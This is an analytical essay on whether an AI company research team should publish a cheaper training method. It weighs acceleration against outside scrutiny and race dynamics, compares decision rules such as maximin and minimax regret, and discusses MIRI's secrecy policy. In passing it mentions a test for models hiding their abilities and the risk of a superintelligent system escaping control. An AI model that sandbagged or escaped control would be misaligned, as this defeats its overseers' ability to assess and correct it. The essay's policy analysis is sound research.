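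张 (2026) reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the techniques looked similar to him and that Anthropic's proof gives a slightly stronger result.

These cases make it more plausible that a rival already has, or soon will have, the team's result. But the gap between two postings is a poor measure of how long rediscovery takes. A company may hold a finished result for days or weeks and release it when it hears that a competitor is about to publish. The discoveries could therefore be much further apart than the announcements, and the first company to publish may not have been the first to make the discovery.

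Simultaneous discoveries also attract more attention than discoveries with no rival. Самойлова mentions that an internal OpenAI model had earlier solved 372 mathematical problems, so a few matching pairs come from a large pool of results. On the same day as the VP and VNP proofs, three academics posted a faster method for a classic network problem, whose main ideas came from an OpenAI model. Aaronson also wrote about that result and mentioned no rival.

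Another pair of papers shows why such discoveries are less independent than they look. Hall described in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* how Seyoon Ragavan, a student at MIT, and two professors in California solved the same quantum cryptography problem in July 2026 and submitted their papers three hours apart. Ragavan and one of the professors had heard the question at the same institute earlier that month, and both teams gave it to the same OpenAI model. Ragavan had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed.

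If the team found its training method by asking an obvious question of a model anyone can use, it should assume that others can do the same within weeks. If the method depended on private data, an unusual idea or years of failed experiments, the July case is much less relevant.

Training methods could take longer to rediscover than mathematical results. Mathematicians publish lists of open problems, so everyone knew where to look. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, describes the AI companies as particularly keen to settle P versus NP, the famous problem behind VP and VNP. But nobody has a list of the tricks that would make training cheaper. These tricks can also be harder to verify, because a computer can check a proof, while a laboratory may have to pay for several large training runs before it knows that a trick works at full scale.

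Other differences point the other way. Every large AI company always wants cheaper training and would profit from it directly. Bostrom also notes that employees and interns take ideas with them when they change jobs.

The second discoverer may also decide not to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic gained prestige by publishing proofs, but a company that finds a cheaper training method may prefer to keep the savings to itself. Leading laboratories would then all have the method within months, while universities would wait years for it. The team can account for this by running the calculation separately for each group, using the date when that group would get the method, and adding the results.

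A research team's best evidence of how soon others would rediscover its method may be its company's own records. The team can list the methods that the company found and kept private over the past few years, and look up when an outside group published each one. Methods that nobody has published yet belong on the list too, even though the time to rediscover them is still unknown. Leaving them out would make rediscovery look faster than it is.

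### Automated research

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which affects several of the team's estimates. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) think automation will plausibly speed up AI progress somewhat, though a shortage of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could limit the effect. They found little data on automation's consequences, so it is unclear, for instance, whether safety teams gain as much from it as other teams do.

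They want companies to record how researchers spend their time, how computing power is divided between projects, and how much AI speeds up each kind of research. The team works at an AI company and could collect some of these figures about its own colleagues, which would give it a better estimate of the gain per adopter than an outsider's guess.

Automation probably shortens the time to rediscovery, because more researchers, human or artificial, are looking for the same things. It may also raise the gain per adopter. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can run as many copies of an automated researcher as its computing power allows. A training method that needs less computing power therefore leaves more for running copies.

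The two effects could leave *A* unchanged and still affect the decision. Suppose automation cuts the time to rediscovery from 200 days to 100 and doubles the gain from 20% to 40%. Publication still speeds AI up by ten days. But the universities now get the method only 100 days sooner, so *k* may fall from 2 to 1, unless automation helps their safety work as much as it helps the companies. If it does fall to 1, *A* is ten times *k* instead of five times, which raises the break-even probability from 0.4 to 0.45.

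## Publishing by default

A team that has checked its assumptions and estimated how much publishing would speed up AI progress may still not know whether the speedup is good. One rule for this situation is to publish unless there is a specific reason not to, and not to count this uncertainty as such a reason.

To give a specific reason for withholding work, somebody has to identify a harm and explain how publication would cause it. For example, the code might expose a security hole, or the training data might include private medical records. "It would speed up AI, and that might be bad" doesn't qualify, because the speed-up might equally be good. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to withhold, so without such a reason the team publishes, even if nobody has shown that publishing is useful.

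Four main arguments support the rule. If it is unknown whether faster AI progress is good or bad, the possible benefits and harms cancel out, so the decision should depend on the other effects of publishing. Technical progress has mostly been good for people. Outsiders who can see research can help make it safer. And researchers who choose case by case what to keep secret will make mistakes and favour themselves.

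### Does acceleration cancel out?

If faster AI progress is equally likely to be good or bad, and the good and the harm would be the same size, the acceleration term in the payoff formula is zero for any *A*. The team could then publish whenever *k* is positive, without estimating the days gained.

In practice the odds are never exactly even, and then *A* matters again. The break-even probability can also be written as

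*p* = 1/2 − *k*/(2*A*)

With *k* = 2 and *A* = 10, the break-even probability is 0.4, so *p* can be up to ten percentage points below 50% before publishing becomes the worse choice. If publication would bring AI forward by 60 days, the high case in the earlier estimate, the break-even probability is 0.483. That leaves a margin of less than two points, and nobody can judge the effects of faster AI that precisely.

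A team with no evidence might still reach 0.5 through the principle of indifference, which gives all possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. But the result depends on how the team lists the possibilities. If one member lists "good", "bad because safety research falls behind" and "bad because governments fall behind", *p* is one third and publishing is worth −1.3 units. If her colleague instead splits the good outcomes in two, *p* is two thirds and publishing is worth +5.3, even though neither of them has any evidence. Even odds are much easier to defend when the team has weighed evidence on both sides and found it balanced.

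The possible harm and benefit of faster progress may also differ in size, even if they are equally likely. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). About 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. These answers concern AI itself, not its speed, and somebody who expects AI to go well may still want it to arrive later. But they suggest that many researchers think extreme outcomes are possible in both directions, and there is no reason to expect the harm and benefit to be the same size. If the possible harm is larger, acceleration counts against publishing even when good and bad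 outcomes are equally likely. The case for withholding by default usually starts from this point.

### The record of past technology

Bostrom thought in 2017 that faster AI would probably be good in the short and medium term, and he based this largely on past technological progress and economic growth. Industrialisation was hard on many people at first, and average height seems to have fallen. Later, new social policies and fast growth made people healthier and much richer. If AI in the near future resembles past technology, its benefits should greatly outweigh the harm to workers who lose their jobs. He wrote that to deny this, one would almost have to believe that most current technological developments do more harm than good. His claim is stronger than the cancellation argument's, because it puts *p* above 0.5.

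The record is a weaker guide to superintelligence. When Bostrom considered the long term, he stopped extrapolating from the record and asked whether developers could control such systems and whether the people in charge would use them for the common good. Societies had decades to correct the mistakes of industrialisation, but they may not get a second chance if a superintelligent system escapes control. The record is also biased, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it.

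Many AI researchers seem to regard AI as an ordinary technology. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 AI researchers from the summer of 2024. About 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. But a person can worry most about misinformation and still think the risk of extinction is too high. The answers are also more than two years old.

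A year later, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample was small and included people the interviewers recruited because they had written about the subject, so the two results don't contradict each other. The team can reasonably use the historical record to judge the near-term effects of cheaper training, such as better medical software, but shouldn't use it to judge the earlier arrival of superintelligence.

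### Outside scrutiny

Under the cancellation argument, the decision depends on *k*, and outside scrutiny is one of the main reasons to think *k* is positive. Microsoft (2026) argued in an August letter that open models let a broad community find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, while closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Microsoft rents out computing power, so it gains financially when more people run their own models.

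Bostrom noticed a gap in this argument. Secrecy stops outsiders from making a system safer, but it also stops them from making it more capable, so the two effects seem to balance. He thought safety might still gain more from openness. Developers find out fairly quickly if their system doesn't work, but they can wrongly believe it is safe for much longer, so they need outsiders more to correct mistakes about safety. Safety also benefits everybody, so outside researchers and their funders may give it a larger share of their effort than a company would.

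This is open to doubt. Outsiders may prefer to work on capabilities because it is more fun or better for their careers. Bostrom also expected safety research to be fairly open anyway, so more openness across the whole field would add less to safety work than to capabilities work, where more is kept secret.

Scrutiny also depends on what the team releases. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), researchers tried to replicate AI studies and reproduced 86% of those that shared both code and data, but only 33% of those that shared data alone. Some of the gap may exist because careful researchers are more likely to share their code. Even so, a paper without code is evidently hard to check.

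It is also hard to copy, which is why Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, considered papers and data less dangerous to share than code. The team therefore can't get the full benefit of scrutiny without making its method easy for rivals to adopt. That benefit may be modest for a training method, because Microsoft's argument is about inspecting finished models for flaws. Outsiders might still discover that models trained this way are less reliable, which would be useful to know.

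### The tighter race

Openness can also make *k* negative, mainly by bringing competitors closer together. This effect is separate from acceleration. If the leading company already uses the cheaper method, *A* could be close to zero, but a paper would still help everyone behind the leader catch up.

Besides losing the room to pause, a leader with close competitors can't adopt safety measures that make its system worse without risking its lead. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Only a developer far ahead of its rivals could accept that slowdown for a while. The more developers are near the front, the more likely at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree to wait.

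Some people hope that having many competing AI systems would be a protection, because the others could hold back one that went wrong. Bostrom was sceptical, partly because openness makes the systems more alike. If every company adopts the team's method and it has a hidden flaw, all their models may share that flaw.

Openness makes a monopoly on the benefits of AI less likely, but it can also help a small group build advanced AI first. Bostrom illustrates this with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. Suppose that building advanced AI takes three new ideas, and that a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each one. If everybody works in secret, the lone researcher has a 0.1% chance of finding all three, while a group of ten that pools its ideas has a chance of about 28%, which is roughly 280 times as high. If the first two ideas are public, the chances are 10% and 65%, so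 the group is only 6.5 times as likely to succeed. Whether this is good depends on who the small groups are. Training methods that need less compute also help small groups, since they can do more with the few computers they have.

Whether these effects are good or bad depends on whose interests count. Bostrom thought a tighter race was probably bad for reducing existential risk. He found it more plausible that a tighter race would be good for people alive today, because it makes it more likely that many people share in the benefits. For each of them, getting some share of an enormously rich future matters much more than getting a large one. A team member who gives priority to people alive today may therefore favour publishing because of both *A* and *k*, while a colleague who counts all generations equally opposes it for the same two reasons.

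Bostrom pointed out that if advanced AI is still far off, anything published now will have spread by the final stage of the race, so publishing it won't make the race closer when that matters most. This was a good reason to be relaxed about publishing in 2017, but it is much weaker at the end of 2026, when AI systems do a growing share of AI research.

### Error and self-interest

Companies can make money by keeping a method secret, so it is convenient for them to believe that publishing it would be irresponsible. Bostrom saw this problem in his own suggestion that an exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded group might do better to stay closed, because less conscientious outsiders could dilute its efforts. He noted that most groups will think this description fits them, whether or not it does.

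Field and colleagues asked interviewees whether companies would release models that can do AI research. The most common reason interviewees gave for expecting companies to withhold them was competitive advantage, which came up in 12 interviews. Limited computing power came up in 10, and security or the spread of dangerous capabilities in 6. These predictions are about models, not papers, but they support the suspicion that safety is often not the main motive for secrecy.

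A default of publishing makes it harder for a company to present a commercial secret as a public service. But publishing also helps with reputation and recruitment, so the team may be slow to notice a good reason to withhold, and the default does nothing to correct that bias. A firm rule of withholding would limit the team's discretion just as well. The risk of self-interested decisions is therefore a reason to have a rule, but not a reason to choose publishing over withholding.

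### Different defaults for different findings

"Research" covers several kinds of information, and Bostrom reached a different verdict on each. In the near term he favoured more openness of almost any kind. In the long term he was more selective:

| What a developer shares | Verdict for the long term | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, if they don't reveal too much else | Other developers can use them, and outsiders can improve them |
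| Values, goals and governance | Generally good | Rivals who expect to gain from each other's success have less reason to cut corners |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Governments and the public can prepare, but developers may race harder if they know how close their rivals are |
| Science, algorithms and source code | Doubtful | They tighten the race, though less so if advanced AI is far off |

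Publishing by default suits the top two rows of the table well, but if advanced AI may be close, it is hard to justify for the bottom row, which includes the team's method.

Krakovna also wanted different guidelines for different kinds of information, and suggested that a developer might publish the code that defines a system's objective without the code that pursues it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), based on how well the developer has assessed the risks and demonstrated safety.

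Papers often contain several kinds of information. A paper on a new safety technique may have to explain how the authors trained their model, and that explanation may be more useful to rivals than the technique. The team can account for this by estimating *k* for the actual paper instead of relying on its label.

Suppose the team has a second finding, a test that detects when a model is hiding what it can do. The test might help developers a little with capabilities too, since they could use it to get more out of their models. With invented numbers, the two findings compare as follows:

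| | Test for hidden abilities | Cheaper training method |
|---|---|---|
| Help to outside safety research | +5 | +4 |
| Outside scrutiny | +2 | +1 |
| Benefits of AI spread more widely | 0 | +1 |
| Tighter race | −1 | −4 |
| ***k*** | **+6** | **+2** |
| ***A*** | **1** | **10** |
| Value of publishing if faster AI is good | +7 | +12 |
| Value of publishing if faster AI is bad | +5 | −8 |

The team should publish the test regardless of whether faster AI is good or bad. For the training method, even *k* is uncertain, because it is a small difference between larger numbers. If the tighter race does 8 units of harm instead of 4, *k* becomes −2. The cancellation argument then favours withholding, since publishing is worth −2 at even odds, and *p* would have to exceed 0.6 to justify publishing. The team's estimate of the race therefore matters as much as its view of acceleration. It could start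 by estimating how many months ahead its company is and how much of that lead the paper would give away.

### What researchers say about sharing

AI researchers have long supported some checks on publication. In a 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at the top machine-learning conferences, a strong majority thought that institutions should review research for potential harms before publishing it.

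In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), and 98% agreed with a similar statement. The statement referred only to "potential harms", so it is unclear whether the experts would count acceleration as one. Such a review is compatible with publishing by default if reviewers look for specific harms and approve everything else.

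The experts' other answers resemble Bostrom's table. Nobody disagreed that companies should publish their strategies for making their systems safe. But most thought that companies should not release powerful models openly unless they can show that doing so is safe, and about 14% disagreed. The survey isn't fully independent of the earlier literature, because its respondents included Dafoe, Shevlane, Whittlestone and Krakovna, who had all written about openness in AI.

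Some researchers now worry about secrecy itself. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best systems for coding and AI research to themselves. The most common concerns were that power would become concentrated and that AI progress would speed up in secret. Almost all of the researchers favoured more transparency. They most often proposed that companies report how far they have automated their research and let outsiders see more of how they use their models internally.

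Companies could do both without publishing any training methods. The interviews therefore support openness about capabilities and plans, but they offer little evidence on whether the team should release its paper. The team could tell a government that training has become much cheaper and still keep the method secret.

### When the default holds

Publishing by default works best for findings like the test for hidden abilities, where *k* is clearly positive and larger than *A*. The team then only needs to check for specific harms.

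Publishing by default needs more justification for findings that mainly make AI more capable. *k* must stay positive after an honest estimate of the race, and the possible harm from acceleration must not exceed the possible good. The team also needs evidence that *p* is above 1/2 − *k*/(2*A*), not just a lack of evidence that it is below.

A university group that expects superintelligence to be decades away can meet these conditions fairly easily. The historical record covers most of the effects the group expects, and its method will have spread long before the final stage of the race. A team whose company leads other AI companies by a few months, and whose method could bring AI forward by weeks, will find them much harder to meet.

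## Withholding by default

A team that can't justify publishing by default could withhold by default and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish. If a paper would speed up AI, and that might be bad, the team would then have enough reason to withhold it.

This default applies the precautionary principle, a family of rules from environmental policy for guarding against serious harm before anyone can prove it is coming. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998 goes further by calling for precautions and putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

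Caution could mean any of three rules, which people often confuse. A team that follows maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A team that follows minimax regret picks the option that, at worst, falls least short of what would have been the best choice in hindsight. A team with a threshold rule withholds whenever the chance that publication contributes to a catastrophe exceeds a fixed level.

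### Maximin and minimax regret

In the payoff table, publishing leads to +12 or −8 and withholding to 0 either way, so maximin favours withholding.

For minimax regret, the team works out how far each option falls short of the better one in each column:

| | Regret if faster progress is good | Regret if faster progress is bad | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Withhold | 12 | 0 | 12 |

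Publishing has the smaller maximum, so minimax regret favours publishing. The two rules give opposite advice about the same paper.

Philosophers disagree about whether maximin or minimax regret should be called precaution. The encyclopedia describes an example by Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary, or might fail, and would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. The worst result is −17 for treating the lake and −12 for doing nothing, so maximin favours doing nothing. But the largest regret is 5 for treating it and 7 for doing nothing, so minimax regret favours treatment. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks that taking precautions means avoiding the worst cases.

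Maximin ignores probabilities, so it would favour withholding even if the team were 99% sure that faster AI was good. Publishing would then be worth 11.8 units on average.

Maximin's advice also depends on where the team sets zero. In the payoff table, 0 stands for the world without the team's paper, whatever that world is like. But faster AI might be good because the world is in trouble without it, perhaps because engineered pandemics are likely. Suppose this makes the "good" column 50 units worse for both options. Publishing then leads to −38 or −8, and withholding to −50 or 0. The worst outcome now comes from withholding, so maximin favours publishing. The regrets are still 8 and 12, because they depend only on the difference between the options in each column.

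With two options and two possible states of the world, minimax regret always gives the same answer as maximising expected value at *p* = 0.5. This is a problem for a team that adopts the rule because it can't defend a probability, since the team is then acting as if the odds were even. But splitting "bad" into two kinds of bad doesn't change the answer under minimax regret, whereas it did under the principle of indifference.

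The choice can change, however, if the team adds an option that it won't take. Suppose the team could also campaign for a slowdown, which would be worth +6 if faster progress is bad and −5 if it is good. Publishing would then fall 14 units short of the best choice if faster progress is bad. The largest regrets would be 14 for publishing, 12 for withholding and 17 for campaigning, so the team should withhold.

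"Regret" in this rule means the difference between two payoffs, not how foolish the team would feel afterwards. A team that published at good odds and was unlucky would not have made a mistake.

### When the harm is larger than the good

Now suppose the harm from acceleration is three times as large as the good. Publishing is still worth +12 if faster progress is good, but 2 − 30 = −28 if it is bad.

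| | Harm equal to the good | Harm three times the good |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing if faster progress is good | +12 | +12 |
| Publishing if faster progress is bad | −8 | −28 |
| Maximin | Withhold | Withhold |
| Minimax regret | Publish | Withhold |
| Expected value | Publish if *p* is above 0.4 | Publish if *p* is above 0.7 |

Minimax regret now also favours withholding. It does so whenever the harm exceeds 1 + 2*k*/*A* times the good, which is 1.4 times in this example.

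A team that simply maximises expected value also becomes much more reluctant to publish. At a 60% chance that faster AI is good, for example, the expected value of publishing drops from +4 to −4. The team reaches that answer without a special rule for cautious people. The case for withholding therefore depends mostly on how bad the bad outcome would be, and the team should debate that before debating decision rules.

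Even defenders of maximin rely on unequal stakes. According to the encyclopedia, Stephen Gardiner would apply it only when nobody can judge the probabilities reliably, the people deciding care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic.

The team meets the condition about probabilities, but with equal stakes it fails the two conditions about outcomes, because it cares about a gain of 12 and can accept a loss of 8. If the bad outcome is human extinction, that loss is unacceptable, but withholding a paper that would make AI arrive ten days sooner doesn't guarantee that humanity avoids extinction.

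The philosopher Daniel Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that these conditions pick out easy cases, in which other rules would agree with maximin anyway. They therefore give little guidance in harder cases. The right-hand column of the table is an easy case for any team whose *p* is well below 0.7.

How much the harm from faster progress would differ in size from the benefit depends partly on why faster progress might be good. If the benefit is mainly getting new medicines ten days sooner, the harm is far larger for the team member who counts all generations equally. If it is mainly earlier protection against other dangers that could end humanity, the benefit and the harm are of the same kind, and she has no general reason to count one as three times the other.

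### A higher bar for acceleration

In February 2023, the AI safety company Conjecture argued in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that speeding up public progress towards AGI is obviously bad if you think there is more than a 10% chance that unaligned AGI (AGI that doesn't do what people want) leads to catastrophe. Conjecture allowed for exceptions, as most people do with stealing, but only if the case for them was "overwhelming".

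One reason Conjecture gave for withholding research by default is that investors, journals and the press all reward work that makes AI more capable. People therefore look harder for arguments in favour of advancing capabilities and find more of them, so a merely plausible argument is weak evidence that advancing them is good. Conjecture also pointed out that a single group can speed up AI progress without anyone else's agreement.

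The point about incentives gives the team good reason to distrust its own estimate of *p*. If the team starts at 0.6 and the stakes are equal, it would become indifferent about publishing only if it believed wishful thinking had added 0.2. But the commercial motive for secrecy pushes the other way, so the correction could go in either direction.

The 10% threshold is harder to defend, because it concerns how dangerous AI is, not how speed affects the danger. All six sets of assumptions in the earlier test put the risk at launch at 10%, and faster progress was good under three of them. Raising the risk to 11% would change none of those answers. Conjecture's rule also depends on extra time making AI safer by enough to justify the wait, and the team doesn't know whether it would.

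Conjecture also rejected the excuse that somebody else will soon make the same discovery. It argued that progress is roughly exponential for a while, so a small step early on can have large effects later. The resulting gap in capability does grow, though the time saved may stay constant. If capability doubles every year and a paper raises it by 10%, every later milestone arrives about 50 days sooner, whether the paper comes out early or late. The time saved would grow only if the paper also raised the rate of growth, for example by speeding up automated AI research.

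Conjecture also warned that small accelerations would quickly add up if every safety researcher excused them. That is true, but if faster progress is good, the benefits add up too. A larger total effect makes the choice matter more, but it doesn't show whether acceleration is good or bad.

Some safety researchers would go further and publish almost nothing about AI, including their safety research. They argue that far more people are trying to make AI powerful than to make it safe, so nearly any finding helps the larger group more. They add that even a small acceleration is bad. They assume that acceleration is harmful, so their argument shouldn't persuade a team that doubts this. Others reply that ideas which greatly advance AI are rare, and that people seldom adopt an idea without strong evidence that it works. This may reassure a theorist who only has a hunch, but not a team that already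 has evidence its method works.

### Harm from withholding

The main objection to all these rules is that withholding could also contribute to a catastrophe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the general argument in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He wrote that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulating, doing nothing and every step in between all create risks. People think it guides them because they look at only some of those risks. They notice losses more than missed gains, and they assume that nature is safe unless humans interfere. A team makes a similar mistake if it pictures a disaster caused by its paper and treats a world without the paper as safe.

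Withholding leaves humanity exposed for longer to other threats, and it may let one company pull far ahead in secret.

Withholding research could also make progress more abrupt. Conjecture quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that holding back a training technique makes people underestimate AI for longer, which slows progress now but makes later change faster and more sudden. Conjecture replied that finding out what existing systems can do itself advances AI. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason step by step. A small circle of people knew the trick for a few years, and once it became public, companies trained their models to reason this way. The example supports the claim that secrecy slows progress, but it doesn't show that the later jump is harmless.

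A common reply to Sunstein is that precautions should start only once the evidence of harm passes a threshold. Steel answers that the harm from the precaution may pass the same threshold. The earlier model that counts all generations shows how this could happen to the team. Suppose its paper brings AI forward by ten days, the world launches superintelligence at a 10% risk of catastrophe, and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Publishing costs ten days of safety work, and withholding adds ten days of exposure to other dangers. If the team refuses any option that adds more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, it gets these results:

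| Yearly risk that other dangers end humanity | Risk added by publishing | Risk added by withholding | The rule forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 40,000 | Publishing |
| 2% | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 2,000 | Both |

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* explains that Steel's own solution requires the rule to state which harm triggers it, how much evidence of that harm is enough, and what precaution follows. The rule must also be consistent, so that it never both recommends a precaution and advises against it.

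With a 2% yearly risk from other dangers, the team can make its rule consistent by moving the threshold to 1 in 3,000. The rule then forbids only withholding, so the precautionary choice is to publish. But the team had to estimate both risks to find a threshold that works, and in this model, comparing them is already enough to tell whether faster progress is good. A consistent threshold rule is therefore little help to a team that can't make that comparison.

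The team could instead name a single harm, such as losing control of AI, and ignore the rest. The philosopher Per Sandin defends something similar with the example of giving antibiotics before surgery. He calls this a precaution against infection but not against the spread of resistant bacteria. Steel objects that anyone deciding on good medical practice should also consider resistance. The same objection applies to a team that counts the dangers of AI but not the dangers AI might prevent.

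A better reason for treating the two kinds of harm differently is that many people think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel rejects this as a defence of precautionary regulation, because regulating is also an act and can cause harm. A research team is in a different position, since publishing is an act and withholding mostly is not. Someone who accepts the moral distinction can therefore consistently give extra weight to harm from publishing. She should say openly that the extra weight reflects a moral view, not a higher chance that publishing will end badly.

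Withholding also has more ordinary drawbacks. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, an essay on a discussion forum, argues that when only the people who worry about AI hold back, they slow it slightly and lose much of their influence over it. For instance, the developers of the most advanced systems never see the safety research that others keep private. In the running example, *A* is small and *k* is large. A commenter agreed that these drawbacks were real but wanted researchers to weigh them case by case, and withheld some findings on that basis. The essay is mainly about safety research, so it is more relevant to the team's test for hidden abilities than to its training method.

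### MIRI's policy

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, November 2026) reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release some internal models. This concern is about models, not research findings.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, has tried withholding findings by default. In its *2018 Update* (November 2018), MIRI announced that most of its results would stay internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. The news site Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about openness.

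MIRI was fairly sure that speeding up AI would be bad, since it saw AGI as a likely cause of existential catastrophe. But it couldn't predict whether its theoretical work would speed AI up. Some ideas are like interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that keeps track of rounding errors, which makes results more trustworthy but will never make computers faster. Others are like probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat but was central to developing software that can. MIRI thought it might take years to tell which kind of idea it had found. It was therefore uncertain about *A*, while the team with the training method is uncertain about *p*.

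Another of MIRI's reasons for withholding research had little to do with acceleration. Its researchers had noticed that they avoided certain lines of thought in case these turned out to be dangerous to share. They said they could think more freely when they met and agreed to keep the discussion private.

MIRI expected withholding research by default to make hiring and fundraising harder. Outside researchers would give less feedback and learn less from MIRI, and keeping secrets would take effort. MIRI called these drawbacks substantial, but still expected its research to go faster overall.

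The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes a December 2020 assessment that the research programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI has since moved its main effort to policy and communications. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee wrote that another research push, in 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee also thought that outsiders might overestimate how much MIRI had held back for fear of speeding up AI. These failures don't show that secrecy was a mistake, because ambitious theoretical research often fails when done openly too.

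The most detailed account of working under MIRI's secrecy rules is *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), which describes a small team that began work there in September 2022. Kwa, a member of the team, said that it had been too cautious and should have shared more. The team's mentor, Nate Soares, withheld many of his ideas from them because those ideas were close to insights about capabilities. Members needed his approval to pass on anything he told them. Since the point of the project was to learn to think as he did, they struggled to tell which ideas were theirs to share, which discouraged them from sharing any. When they eventually talked to an outside researcher, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner.

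Kwa's teammates did not all agree with him. Jeremy Gillen found the secrecy rules "basically reasonable" and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. Peter Barnett said his feelings about the project were between Kwa's and Gillen's. Kwa also blamed inexperience, poor communication and a lack of concrete problems.

Testimony like this is good evidence of secrecy's drawbacks, because it comes from people who experienced them. It is much weaker evidence that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. Nobody on the team could observe the acceleration in AI progress that secrecy may have prevented, and no similar team was working in the open for comparison. Kwa argued that because the team was stuck, its ideas probably weren't very dangerous. This is reasonable in hindsight, but MIRI had to set its policy before it knew how the work would turn out.

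His criticism also applies less to a finished result than to work in progress. MIRI's researchers needed outsiders to tell them whether their ideas were any good, while the team with the cheaper training method already knows that its method works. Kwa suggested that researchers could work in public until they began to produce impressive results and then go private, and the team already has an impressive result.

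## Choosing when no probability can be defended

A team that can't justify either default can use the third rule, which is to defer to cluelessness. It then needs a way to choose without a value for *p*.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Nobody can foresee most of the consequences of what they do. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds and so changes which children they conceive, and what those children do will matter far more than the help did. But for any story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless, because the matching stories deserve equal probabilities and cancel out in the expected value.

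Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are some reasons to think that one option's unforeseen effects will tend to be much better than another's, other reasons to think they will tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is giving money for bed nets that protect children from malaria. Saving children probably changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nothing justifies treating them as exactly balanced.

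The uncertainty about acceleration looks like the complex kind, because the reasons for and against accelerating rest on different evidence and partly on different values. Acceleration could bring medicines and protection against pandemics sooner, but it could leave less time for safety research. The team's paper will also change who meets whom at conferences, and so which children are born, but the team can ignore that effect.

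*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If so, the team is no better off, since it would have to worry about the conferences as well.

### A range instead of a number

Greaves suggests that people in this position should perhaps have imprecise credences, which means holding a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the team settles on a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for *p*. This means that the evidence doesn't favour any number in the range over the others, not that one of them is right and the team hasn't found it yet.

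Publishing is then worth between −2 units (at *p* = 0.3) and +6 (at *p* = 0.7). Under a rule that philosophers call maximality, an option is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. Publishing has a higher expected value than withholding at 0.7 but a lower one at 0.3, so the team may do either.

It would be easy to mistake this for a tie, but a tie disappears as soon as one option improves a little. The table shows what happens when *k* rises, for a team that is sure *p* is exactly 0.4 and for a team with the range:

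| | *p* is exactly 0.4 | *p* is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 2 | 0: tie | −2 to +6: either is permissible |
| *k* = 2.5 | +0.5: publish | −1.5 to +6.5: either is permissible |
| *k* = 4.5 | +2.5: publish | +0.5 to +8.5: publish |

Raising *k* to 2.5 breaks the tie but doesn't help the team with the range. That team's options stay incomparable until *k* rises above 4 or falls below −4, so arguing about whether *k* is 2 or 2.5 would be a waste of effort.

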